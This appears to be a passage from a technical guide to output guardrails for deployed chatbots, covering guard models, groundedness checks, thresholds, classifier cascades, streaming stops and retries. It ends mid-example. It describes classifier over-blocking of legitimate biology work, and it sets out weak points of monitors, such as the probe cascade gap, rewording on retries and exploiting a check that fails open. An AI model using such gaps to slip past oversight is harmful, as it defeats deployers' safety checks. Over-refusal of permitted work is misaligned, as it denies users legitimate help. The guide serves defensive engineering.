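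| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | one rule | 37.5% | 28.4% | 5.2% |

gpt-oss-safeguard could barely read a whole policy with exceptions, but the larger version came close to GPT-5.5 when it judged one rule at a time. However, Zhang and colleagues had already grouped the relevant parts of the policy for each rule. A deployer would have to do this grouping itself, and checking each response against a policy with 29 rules would take 29 calls.

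The scoring is again strict. An average conversation broke between five and seven rules, and a guard that missed one got no credit, though the shop may only need to know that a response broke some rule. A more lenient measure is the share of disagreements among all the rules that either the guard or the answer key marked as broken. On independent rules, this was 18.0% for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and 10.3% for GPT-5.5, both reading the whole policy. The answer key may also contain mistakes, because models wrote the conversations and policies and voted on the labels. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with the labels more than 90% of the time.

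A common error was reacting to a keyword without checking who had made the statement and whether they meant it. GPT-5.5 sometimes counted a claim against the chatbot when the chatbot had only attributed it to someone else or had denied it. When a rule had an exception, models often applied the exception because one phrase seemed to trigger it, and overlooked context that ruled it out.

#### Whether the guard uses the policy

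A guard can reach the right verdict without relying much on the policy, because many rules forbid things that look bad anyway. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested for this by deleting from the policy the rule that each example broke, which made "safe" the correct verdict, and running the guard again. DynaGuard, a guard trained to read policies, changed its verdict in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned before answering.

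The order of the rules mattered too. Shuffling them lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%, although the policy's meaning hadn't changed. Li and colleagues were presenting a competing guard, so they had an interest in finding faults in DynaGuard, but a deployer can easily repeat both tests on its own rules.

Willner has noticed that the largest models tend to label content in line with their own safety training. A strict guard may therefore keep flagging content that the deployer has decided to allow.

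Roblox Guard 1.0 also takes its list of categories at run time. It has an F1 of 79.6 on Roblox's test set, compared with 66.3 for GPT-4o, and needs about 0.87 seconds per verdict. Much of its lead may come from practice on Roblox's rules. About 45% of its training examples were synthetic, from a process that started with a policy document listing the safety categories, and a version trained without the synthetic examples scored only 20.3. A deployer with very different rules shouldn't expect the same result, although Nandwana and colleagues present it as evidence that the guard can adapt to detailed rules without special tuning.

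*AdaGuard* (2026) reports a higher score, an F1 of 88.2, on policies that its 4-billion-parameter guard model hadn't seen in training. The much larger Gemma-4-26B scored 88.8 on the same test. But the test covered users' inputs, not responses, and the policies came from AdaGuard's own developers.

### Wording that two people would apply the same way

Vague rules lead to inconsistent verdicts even if the guard applies them carefully. Suppose the shop's policy contains the rule "Do not give legal advice", and the assistant writes "Under EU law, you can cancel an online order within 14 days." One reviewer might flag the sentence because it tells a customer about their rights, while another might pass it as general information that anyone could look up. Both readings fit the rule, so a guard might reach either verdict depending on small differences in the response.

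The shop could rewrite the rule like this:

- Flag the response if it states what the law allows or requires, or recommends a legal step such as going to court.
- Do not flag the response if it only describes the shop's own policy or gives the contact details of an advice service.
- "Under EU law, you can cancel an online order within 14 days": flag.
- "Our policy lets you return shoes within 30 days": do not flag.

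Both reviewers would now flag the sentence about EU law. If the shop decides it wants customers to have this information, it could list the example as allowed instead, and the rule would be just as clear.

Databricks similarly advises deployers to describe narrowly what the guard should flag, include counterexamples, and add a few worked examples for ambiguous cases, because examples improve consistency more reliably than longer instructions.

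An easy way to find vague rules is to have two employees label the same responses separately. If they often disagree, no guard can match both sets of labels, and any accuracy figure for that rule will depend on whose labels the deployer used. Willner says these tools work for categories where people can reach reasonable agreement, but may not work for a standard such as "this feels creepy".

### One call or several: GOV.UK Chat

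GOV.UK Chat is the British government's chatbot for questions about its published guidance. Its developers explained why they added an output check in a July 2024 decision record, *Output guardrails* (2024). Red-teamers, who deliberately try to make a system misbehave, had exposed several problems that the developers didn't think they could solve by changing the model's instructions. The record doesn't list the problems. A few months later, the Government Digital Service (2024) acknowledged in *GOV.UK Chat understanding and addressing jailbreaking in our generative AI experiment* that its internal tests had produced unwanted responses, but considered it very unlikely that a typical user would see one.

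The developers compared three designs:

| Design | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A separate call for each rule | transparent and flexible, since each rule can use a different model | slower, more expensive, more likely to reach the provider's usage limits |
| One call for all the rules | faster and cheaper | less transparent, and the complicated prompt may fail |
| A model fine-tuned on examples | accurate | needs a large training set and retraining |

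With a live pilot approaching, the developers chose to check each answer with a single call to GPT-4o. If the answer failed, the user got a general message that didn't identify the rule it had broken. The record mentions good accuracy in tests but gives no figures. False positives worried the developers most, because they would make the chatbot less useful. They accepted the risk of missing some bad answers because the pilot was closed to the public. They also put off examining how the order and ranking of the rules affected the check.

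Later research supports parts of this decision. In SafePyramid, GPT-5.5 did better on independent rules when it read them all together, so a single call isn't necessarily a compromise for a strong general model with a simple list. A single call would be a poor choice for gpt-oss-safeguard with a policy full of exceptions. The results Li and colleagues got from shuffling policies also show that the developers were right to treat the order of the rules as an open question.

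As of April 2026, the design was much the same. According to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the system still makes one call, which tests the answer against numbered rules on subjects such as personal data, illegal activity and political rhetoric. A verdict of `True | "3, 4"` means the answer broke rules 3 and 4. A separate check examines the user's question for attempts to override the chatbot's instructions.

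The models have changed, though. *Use Anthropic SDK for Anthropic models* (2025) records that Claude models were composing the answers by July 2025, and the guardrail documentation now directs developers to Anthropic's tools for testing the prompts. In May 2026, the Government Digital Service announced in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) that it was opening the chatbot to all users of the GOV.UK app. The 2024 reason for tolerating missed answers, that few people would see them, therefore no longer applies.

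### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A chatbot can break a company's policy in a polite and helpful answer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked two flights and applied within a week. But Air Canada's policy didn't allow the reduction after travel, as explained on a web page that the chatbot had linked to in its answer.

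In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued it wasn't responsible for information from its chatbot. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and it saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

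Air Canada gave the tribunal no details about the chatbot, so it may not have used a language model, but its answer is still a useful test case. A moderation guard would pass the answer because it contains no threats, insults or help with a crime. A leak check would find no personal data. A rule against promises outside the refund policy should stop it, but only if the check can compare the answer with that policy, because a 90-day deadline sounds like an ordinary refund condition.

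### Groundedness checks

A response is grounded if everything it states follows from the documents it draws on. These documents are often pages the software retrieved for the question and gave to the model. Statements that the documents contradict or don't support are one kind of hallucination, the general term for material a model makes up.

*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a check that works in stages:

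1. It splits the response into separate claims.
2. It compares each claim with short, overlapping sections of the source.
3. It compares each claim again with the whole source, using the earlier result as a guide.

The comparison with short sections is included because a model that reads a long source all at once may overlook a subtle contradiction. The comparison with the whole source finds evidence outside a given section.

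Air Canada's policy supports the answer's claim that the airline offers reduced fares after a death in the family, but contradicts its claim that customers can apply after they have travelled. If a rule requires every statement about refunds to be grounded, that one contradiction is enough to stop the answer.

Code can do part of this checking. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) uses exact and approximate matching to compare values in a response with the source, tests whether related figures add up, and combines the results into a score. This suits prices and dates but is little help in checking a claim such as "you can apply after you have travelled", which contains no value to match.

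#### Errors in splitting and comparing

Language models are fairly good at splitting a response into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims from 15 responses. Only one claim misstated the response it came from, but another 13 made no sense without the surrounding text.

The size of the pieces matters more. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that when a claim still contained several statements, the checking model tended to mark the whole claim as supported even if the evidence covered only some of them. Splitting too finely can remove context that a fragment needs to be understood. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped when each small claim had its own matching evidence and reliable labels,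 but could make results worse when the evidence was coarse and the labels noisy.

A response that leaves out a condition can pass even a careful comparison with the policy. Suppose the refund policy reads "You can return shoes within 30 days if you haven't worn them outside", and the assistant writes "You can return shoes within 30 days." Every word of the answer appears in the policy, but a customer who has worn the shoes outside will wrongly conclude that they can return them. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) treats omissions like this as a separate kind of failure, which its method doesn't solve.

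#### How accurate the checks are

Measured accuracy depends heavily on where the test's errors came from. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained a detector that scored an F1 of 99.6 on HaluEval, a dataset whose makers told a model to invent things. On two datasets of mistakes that models made on their own, it scored between 66 and 69. A deployer who sees a score near 100 for a groundedness check should therefore ask how the developer obtained the errors.

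The natural errors in Chen and colleagues' dataset may be harder than average. The researchers chose questions where one model's answer had little in common with the reference answer, to find more of these errors. They also found that asking a general language model to judge the answers worked about as well as more specialized methods.

The question put to the judging model affects how well it detects unsupported responses. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested a detector on RAGTruth, a collection of real responses with labels for unsupported passages. Its score, the probability that an unsupported response ranks above a supported one, was 0.788 with a general question and 0.880 with a question about faithfulness to the source. Judges can also miss plain inventions. In one of the paper's examples, the judge missed the added phrase "which killed 224 people", although that figure was not in the source.

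Some products with a similar purpose can't test groundedness. Databricks, for example, has a built-in hallucination guardrail that looks for made-up facts and references. The judging model receives only the response, so it can check claims only against what it learned in training, which won't include last week's change to the shop's refund policy.

### When the source is wrong

A groundedness check tests whether an answer matches its source, which may itself be out of date. If the shop has shortened its return period from 30 days to 14 but forgotten to update the policy page, the answer "You have 30 days" will pass the check even though it is wrong. If the assistant gives the correct 14 days, perhaps from a newer message in the customer's account, a check against the old page will flag it.

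The Government Digital Service scores groundedness and factual accuracy separately when it evaluates GOV.UK Chat. An answer is grounded if it strictly follows the pages that the system retrieved, and factually accurate if GOV.UK sources confirm its facts. An answer can faithfully follow an outdated page and still be factually inaccurate. To make this less likely, the service filters the pages in advance, giving priority to authoritative and current ones. But both scores use GOV.UK as the standard, so neither would reveal a mistake in the guidance itself.

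Even a careful legal decision can contain such a mistake. The tribunal in Moffatt v. Air Canada lists fares of $794.98 and $845.38, which add up to $1,640.36, but it gives the total as $1,630.36 and calculates the damages from that. A response that repeated the lower figure would be grounded in the decision but wrong by $10. A check that only compares claims with the text would probably pass it, while one that also adds up the fares could catch it.

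The shop therefore has to keep its documents correct as well as check responses against them. Under the tribunal's reasoning, it would have little excuse if an incorrect page led to a wrong response, because the tribunal held Air Canada responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from the chatbot or a static page.

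## How scores become a decision to ship, change or stop a response

The shop's checks can return different verdicts on the same response, but Ben gets only one message. Some verdicts are matters of fact, such as whether a refund exceeds 50 euros. Others start as a score between 0 and 1, and the deployer must choose the score at which the software acts. A good choice depends on how common bad responses are, how bad each kind of mistake is, and what the software does with a flagged response.

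### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a model writes one million responses, of which 1,000 are harmful. HaloGuard 2.0 has a recall of 80.5% and a false positive rate of 14.3% across its six benchmarks. The table applies those rates to these responses, then repeats the calculation with an illustrative false positive rate of 0.05%.

| | False positive rate 14.3% | False positive rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
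| Harmful responses flagged | 805 | 805 |
| Harmful responses missed | 195 | 195 |
| Good responses flagged | 142,857 | about 500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.6% | 62% |

At 14.3%, a reviewer would have to read almost 180 flagged responses to find one that is harmful. The general formula is

odds that a flag is right = (harmful responses / good responses) × (recall / false positive rate)

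The first fraction is 1/999 here, so a check needs a false positive rate below about 0.08% for most of its flags to be correct. Perfect recall would raise that limit only to 0.1%.

On the benchmarks, 84.1% of HaloGuard 2.0's flags are right. One reason for the gap is that harmful responses make up between 16.7% and 57.4% of each benchmark. The other is that the safe responses are unusually hard to classify. Benchmark makers look for borderline material, such as harmless answers to alarming questions, because easy cases wouldn't separate a good guard from a bad one. Lenin and colleagues report false positive rates of 27.0% on Aegis 2.0, 5.4% on XSTest-Response and zero on HarmBench for the same guard with the same settings. The false positive rate therefore depends on the responses as well as the guard, so the shop has to measure its own.

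False alarms are fairly easy to measure, because an employee can read a sample of the flagged responses and count the mistakes. Misses are much harder to count. In the right-hand column, 195 of the nearly 999,000 responses that passed are harmful, or about one in 5,100. Someone could read a thousand of the responses that passed, find no harmful ones, and still not know whether the check misses a fifth of all harmful responses or every one.

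### Thresholds and the cost of a mistake

If a check's score is a reliable probability p that the response is harmful, the deployer should block the response when

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

which is the same as

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Suppose a shop estimates that a wrongly blocked answer costs it 2 euros in lost goodwill and a harmful answer costs it 198 euros. It should then block any response whose probability of being harmful is above 2 / (2 + 198), or 1%, even though many of the blocked responses will almost certainly be fine.

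But a guard's raw score is rarely the right probability for a deployer's traffic. Suppose a guard learned from data that was half unsafe, and gives a response a score of 0.90, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only one response in 1,000 is harmful in the shop's traffic, the odds become 9 × 1/999, or about 0.9%. The shop should ship this response, even though the guard's score looks damning. (The correction assumes that safe and unsafe responses each look the same in both places, and only the mix differs.)

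A deployer that doesn't trust the probabilities can compare settings by their measured error rates. For example, one guard might have a strict setting with HaloGuard 2.0's benchmark rates and a loose setting with a false positive rate of 0.05% that catches only half of the harmful responses. On the million responses above, the strict setting catches 305 more harmful responses and blocks about 142,000 more good ones, or 467 for each extra catch. It is worth using only if a miss does more than 467 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is plausible for weapon instructions but hard to believe for a rude remark, so it makes little sense to use one threshold for all harm categories.

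Some developers first decide what rate of false alarms to accept. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In most comparisons, they set each classifier's threshold so that it refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then measure how many attacks it stops. This makes classifiers easy to compare, but the choice of 0.1% is a business decision about how many users to inconvenience, and the method doesn't show that it is the right rate.

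### Several verdicts, one response

Suppose a deployer runs four checks on every response, each looking for a different problem. If each wrongly flags 1% of good responses, independently of the others, and any flag is enough to block, the share of good responses that the deployer blocks is

1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9%

If four checks each wrongly reject 1% of good responses, and failing any one check blocks a response, together they would block 1% of good responses if their errors all fell on the same ones and 4% if the errors never overlapped. A deployer can therefore lose a lot of good responses to checks that each look harmless. Requiring two checks to fail before blocking a response isn't a good fix, because a response that leaked a password would then get through if it passed the other checks.

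Requiring agreement makes more sense when two checks look for the same problem. If two independent moderation guards each catch 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flag 1% of good ones, requiring both to flag a response before blocking it reduces wrongful blocks to 0.01% of good responses, but catches only 64% of harmful ones. Guards trained on similar data tend to fail on the same responses, so a second guard changes both rates less than this calculation suggests.

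The verdicts also have to produce a single action, and the simplest rule is to take the strictest. For the response to Ben, it works like this:

| Check | Finding | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation | nothing harmful | ship |
| Leak check | another customer's email address | redact |
| Schema | all three fields valid | ship |
| Order lookup | order A-1093 isn't Ben's | send to a person |
| Refund limit | 40 euros is below 50 | ship |

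An employee reviews the response while Ben waits. If only the leak check had found something, the software would have removed the address and rerun the format check, since redaction can break a valid response. As long as no check changes the text, the order of the checks affects the cost but not the result. Comparing an order number with an account costs almost nothing, so the shop can do that first and skip the guard model for any response it will withhold anyway.

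### Cheap screening and a second opinion

In a cascade, a check that uses little compute examines every response and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate check that uses more compute. Because the first check doesn't block anything itself, it can raise many false alarms without disrupting users.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's earlier system, which used one classifier to examine every input and another to examine every output, without a cascade. The system raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

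In the newer system, the low-compute check is a linear probe, a small set of weights that turns the main model's internal activations into a score. It resembles the classification head on a guard model, but it reuses numbers the main model has already computed to write its answer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. Running a probe requires access to the model's activations, so a company that rents a model from another can't add its own probe.

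The whole system works as follows:

1. The probe scores every exchange while the model is generating.
2. If the score passes a threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, the software sends the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5.
3. The software combines both scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.
4. If the combined score is too high, the software refuses the request or stops the response.

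The weights apply to logits, where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). For example, if the probe gives 0.90 and the classifier 0.20, their logits are 2.20 and −1.39. The weighted sum is 0.58, which corresponds to a probability of 0.64.

Keeping the probe's score in the final decision helps because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to attack the system, a probe combined with a small classifier stopped more attacks than two classifiers combined. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for that comparison using the same exchanges, so the results for every pair are somewhat inflated. They also found that the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did, which is a good reason not to let it refuse anything by itself.

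| System | Computing cost | Share of production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier for everything | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier reads input and output together, which made it harder to fool but increased the compute it needed. The system in the last row uses about a fortieth as much. Most of the saving depends on how little traffic reaches the larger classifier and how little compute the first stage uses. If running the larger classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, running the small classifier in the third row on all traffic takes about a third of a unit, and running the larger one on 10% of traffic brings the total to 0.43. With a probe that uses nearly no compute and escalates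 5.5% of traffic, the total is about 0.055, an eighth as much. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the new system's added compute at roughly 1%.

#### What the 0.05% measures

The 87% drop in refusal rate that Anthropic reports, from 0.38% in the 2025 system to 0.05% in the new one, overstates what the cascade achieved. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems had lower rates than the final one. Changes in training, thresholds or traffic probably account for most of the drop.

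Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as refusals on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The figure comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the classifiers scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the flagged queries may have been harmful, but even if every flag was wrong, the false positive rate can hardly be higher than 0.05%. The figure covers only one narrow group of topics, so a deployer shouldn't expect the same rate from a guard that also checks for insults, self-harm and bad legal advice.

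A flag rate doesn't show how much harm got through. To assess that, Cunningham and colleagues relied on paid attackers, who found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older design. This is good evidence that the new system is harder to break, but it doesn't measure recall, the share of harmful exchanges the system catches. A cascade also has a weak point that a single classifier lacks, because an exchange the probe scores too low never reaches the better classifier.

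### Stopping a response halfway

Many products stream responses, showing the text while the model is still generating it. The check then has to judge an unfinished response, which may be ambiguous. Lenin and colleagues give the example "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. The software may cut off a chemistry lesson if it stops the response there, but it may let the reader see the detailed procedure if it waits.

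The software should stop a harmful response at the point where the harm begins. Streaming therefore adds two possible mistakes to the usual ones. The software can stop a response that would have stayed harmless, or stop a harmful one too late.

The software makes a new decision at every token, so it can wrongly stop a good response at any point. If each token had an independent 0.01% chance of triggering the check, a 500-token response would have a 4.9% chance of being cut off. The real figure would be lower because scores on neighbouring tokens rise and fall together, but if the software acts on single tokens, one mistakenly high score is still enough to cut off a long answer.

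HaloGuard 2.0 stops a response only when one token scores at least 0.975 or two tokens in a row score at least 0.70. If the first five tokens score 0.10, 0.72, 0.40, 0.71 and 0.74, it stops the response at the fifth token, because the fourth and fifth both score above 0.70.

| Token | Score | At least 0.975? | This token and the one before at least 0.70? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | no | – |
| 2 | 0.72 | no | no |
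| 3 | 0.40 | no | no |
| 4 | 0.71 | no | no |
| 5 | 0.74 | no | yes |

The software stops the response at the fifth token. A plain threshold of 0.70 would have stopped it at the second, and one of 0.975 wouldn't have stopped it at all. The multilingual version of the guard stops a response only after three tokens in a row score 0.675 or more, so it would have let this one continue for at least one more token.

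The higher threshold for single tokens is meant to catch harmful answers of one or two words, which a rule that requires a long run of high scores can never stop. The multilingual version has this gap, which benchmarks rarely show because they contain few such short answers.

Anthropic's probe instead takes a running average of its scores, over 16 tokens during training. This suits its purpose because a usable weapons procedure is long, so a two-word answer matters less.

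#### Teaching a guard to wait

The choice of training labels also affects when a guard reacts. Sharma and colleagues trained their output classifier to predict from every prefix whether the whole response would turn out harmful. Cunningham and colleagues point out that doing this in the ordinary way can raise the scores of harmless text. If two responses share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, training pulls the score for the opening towards 0.5.

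Their remedy is to weight each token's error by the score itself:

weight of token t = exp(zₜ / τ) / Σ exp(z / τ)

Here zₜ is the averaged logit at token t, the sum runs over all tokens, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. A token with a low score gets almost no weight, so the probe can score the opening as harmless without a penalty, even in a response that ends badly. A confident alarm in a good response gets a large weight and a large penalty, which is appropriate because one alarm cuts off everything that follows. HaloGuard 2.0 avoids the problem by labelling the tokens before the onset as safe, but this requires training data with a known onset.

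#### How late the stop comes

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard also waits for two tokens in a row, but it uses the labels "unsafe" and "controversial" instead of a numerical threshold. To test its timing, people marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in 813 responses. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the guard's first flag fell in the marked sentence almost 86% of the time, though a flag at the end of a sentence comes after the reader has seen most of it. The guard did worse on 569 examples that included the model's reasoning as well as its answer, catching the unsafe content within 128 tokens in only about 67% of cases. Reasoning is less orderly than a finished answer, and a model may discuss a harmful request at length before declining it.

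Detecting harm earlier can also reduce accuracy. In an earlier round of training, the corrected copy that Lenin and colleagues made after the matched-pair test caught far more mid-response harm than the average of that copy and the original guard. But the copy's F1 on the benchmarks was 76.3, compared with 81.0 for the average, so it gained about five points of mid-response recall for each point of F1 it lost. They suggest that a deployer who cares more about stopping harm early should give the corrected copy more weight in the average, which seems right for a live chat. The benchmarks don't measure timing, so a deployer who picks a streaming guard by F1 alone may get one that reacts late.

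#### What the reader has already seen

When the software stops a stream, the reader has already received everything before the stop, including any harmful text. The chat window can delete this text, but the reader may have already read or copied it.

The remedy is a buffer, which holds back the latest tokens until the check has scored the ones after them. If the harmful passage in the five-token example began at the fourth token, a buffer of two tokens would have kept all of it from the reader. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, a buffer of 40 tokens delays the start of a response by 0.8 seconds, and the text then appears at the usual speed. A buffer only helps if it is longer than the time the guard takes to react, so 40 tokens would have been too few for many of the reasoning examples.

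The rest of the software must also act on the check's result. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, a software error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the output, which made it seem that one attacker had beaten the whole system. Sharma and colleagues concluded that testers should attack the surrounding software as well as the classifier.

Streaming makes little sense for the shop's own response format, because the receiving program can't use an incomplete JSON object. The shop can therefore wait for the complete response and check it without losing anything.

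#### Speed and cost

Checking a response as it streams takes much more compute with a guard that can only classify whole texts than with a streaming guard, which processes each token once. If the whole-text guard rereads the text so far after every 32 tokens of a 3,200-token response, it processes 161,600 tokens in total, about 50 times the length of the response.

Lenin and colleagues report that when HaloGuard 2.0 moderates 64 responses at once on one H100, a data-centre chip, it takes 23.7 milliseconds to check one more token of every response. That averages 0.37 milliseconds per token, but each response still waits the full 23.7 milliseconds. If a model wrote more than about 42 tokens a second, the guard would fall behind, and the reader would either wait or see unchecked text. The developers expect further optimization to shorten the step considerably for a single response.

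### What a retry does to the check

When a check flags a response, the software can have the model generate a new one. This often fixes a formatting error, but it weakens a check on content, because each new response is another chance for the check to miss a violation.

Suppose a check misses 19.5% of bad responses and some request gets a bad response every time. If the software allows three independent attempts, the chance that one gets through is

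1 − 0.805³ = 48%

A check that stops four bad responses in five thus stops only about half of these requests. With ten attempts, it would stop 11%.

Retries look better when the model sometimes answers well. If half of its attempts are bad and the check never flags a good one, the results are:

| | One attempt | Up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient gets a good response | 50% | 78% |
| Recipient gets a bad response | 10% | 15% |
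| Recipient gets nothing | 40% | 7% |

Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the harm. The shop would probably accept it for a rule about tone but not for one protecting other customers' data. Real attempts also aren't independent. A guard that caught one version will often catch a similar one, which lowers these figures. But a retry prompt that explains why the response was flagged may lead the model to reword the same content until it passes. A deployer can limit the damage by allowing only one retry, or by using a lower threshold for any request that has already produced a flag.

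#### Going back a few words

A streaming guard can have the model rewrite only the last part of a response. The Qwen team tested this with a buffer of 40 tokens and up to five retries, on 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. A large model judged 47.5% of the responses safe without the guard and 85.7% with it, so it still judged about one in seven unsafe. The judge's quality score rose from 50.0 to 66.4, and users would have waited for an average of 70 extra tokens.

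Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, go further and claim a statistical guarantee for a similar method. Their software divides a response into claims, mostly at full stops and line breaks. After each claim, a guard scores the risk of the text so far. If the score is too high, the software deletes the latest claim and the model writes another. If the model gets stuck, the software adds random noise to its internal state so that it writes something different.

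To obtain the guarantee, a deployer runs the method on a set of sample prompts, averages the risk scores, and uses a formula to calculate an upper limit for the true average. If the average on 1,000 prompts is 5% and the deployer accepts a 5% chance that the limit is wrong, the limit is just under 7%. In the experiments, which used prompts designed to make models misbehave, the limits were close to the measured risks. The method took about 7 seconds per response, compared with more than 40 seconds for writing ten complete responses and choosing the safest.

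The guarantee covers less than the phrase "certified safe" suggests. Kang and colleagues define risk as one minus the guard's own probability that the response is safe. If the guard mistakes a harmful response for a safe one, the response counts as low risk, and each retry gives the model another chance to produce one. The proof limits the average risk but not the risk of any single response. It also assumes that future prompts resemble the sample, and Kang and colleagues list the quality of the guard and changes in users' behaviour as limitations.

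Contrary to a second theorem in the paper, the method seems to change the relative probabilities of the safe responses, even apart from the noise. Suppose a model opens with claim A or claim B equally often, both harmless, and continues unsafely 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B. Then 10% of its safe responses open with A. But the method never goes back to an opening that the guard has accepted, so half of its responses open with A. Constrained decoding distorts probabilities in the same way. The limit on risk doesn't depend on this theorem.

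### When the check itself breaks

A check can crash, take too long or return a verdict that the software can't read. The deployer has to decide in advance whether the software will then send the response unchecked (failing open) or withhold it (failing closed).

If outages of the check are unrelated to harm, the low base rate of harmful responses favors failing open. If the check is down for 0.1% of the million responses, 1,000 go unchecked, and on average one of those is harmful. Failing closed would withhold 999 good responses to stop it, while the working check misses 195 harmful ones anyway. The estimate of one harmful response doesn't hold if the outage and the harm are connected. Someone who notices that the check is down can send harmful requests until it is back, and a long or strange response may have crashed the check.

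The shop can decide separately for each check whether it fails open or closed. An unvalidated response shouldn't trigger a refund, so the order lookup and the refund limit should fail closed. The leak check should too, because a disclosed address is hard to take back. For moderation of an assistant that writes about parcels, failing open for a few minutes may be reasonable. The software should raise an alarm in either case, because the log of a check that is failing open looks the same as the log of a check that is finding nothing wrong.

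### Handing the request to another model

For its 2026 models, Anthropic can respond to a flag by switching to a less capable model instead of refusing. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains how this works for Claude Fable 5. Classifiers look for requests to carry out restricted biology tasks and for harmful output. When one fires, the software sends the user's request to Opus 5, which knows less about biology. For Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, a narrow set of higher-risk requests either goes to a less capable model or gets no answer, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

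Handing a request to a substitute makes a false alarm cheaper, because the user still gets an answer. In the earlier example, a false alarm cost 2 euros and the threshold was 1%. If the substitute's answer saves four fifths of that loss, the threshold falls to 0.2%. A company with a good substitute can therefore justify a more sensitive classifier, but its users will see more false alarms.

Developers who use these models in their own software need to check for blocks as well as errors. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* shows that the service reports a blocked response as a success, with "refusal" as the reason it stopped. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that if a classifier fires during streaming, the developer's software may already have received part of the answer. A program that checks only for errors could show that fragment as if it were complete. Anthropic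 charges for both a refusal that arrives mid-stream and the fallback answer.

If a system falls back to another model during testing, the results could come from two models. *Fallbacks*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, explains that the software records which model wrote each answer. The automatic fallback works only on Anthropic's own service. On other cloud platforms, the software ignores the setting and gives a warning.

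#### Complaints about over-blocking

Fable 5's safeguards have blocked a good deal of legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges this trade-off in biology and accepted it because misuse there could be catastrophic. It tells users of Fable 5 and 5.1 to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity. It doesn't recommend either model for professional biology research, because the classifiers catch a large share of questions about virology, toxicology and drug design. The fallback model for these questions was chosen for knowing less biology, so its answers may be little more useful to a biologist than a refusal.

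One complaint came from Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* (2026) reports that his sessions in Anthropic's coding tool switched to another model on the first turn almost every time, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". The cause isn't clear, but the greeting was harmless, so the classifier must have reacted to something else or been wrong.

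Anthropic has acknowledged that its safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests, and says that they intervene in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Nobody has independently checked this figure, and the article's headline wrongly attaches it to the word "hello". It also can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of queries that the earlier classifiers flagged, because a session contains many queries. With 20 queries per session, flagging 0.05% of queries would affect about 1% of sessions, and flagging 0.26% would affect 5%. The average also doesn't show how unevenly the flags fall. Most people may never see one, while a disease modeller sees one every day.

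Another complaint was that the safeguards worked out of sight, so users could get weaker answers without knowing why. Anthropic admitted it had made the "wrong tradeoff", Tech Jacks Solutions reports, and began to show users when another model had taken over. Developers now get a reason for each refusal, but they can't tell from it whether the flag was justified. The notices also help people who want to learn what triggers the classifiers. According to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible After Apology* (2026), Anthropic has warned that visible safeguards may be easier to get around, and that false positives may increase while it adjusts the classifiers.

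## What cannot be decided from the response text

Better training data and well-chosen thresholds reduce a check's mistakes, but for some policies there are proofs that no check can eliminate them. The proofs start from different assumptions, so each leaves a deployer with different options.

### What a program will do

Suppose the shop's developers use a coding assistant, and a check has to block any program that would delete the customer database. The assistant returns this:

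```python
n = 4
while is_sum_of_two_primes(n):
    n = n + 2
delete_customer_database()
```

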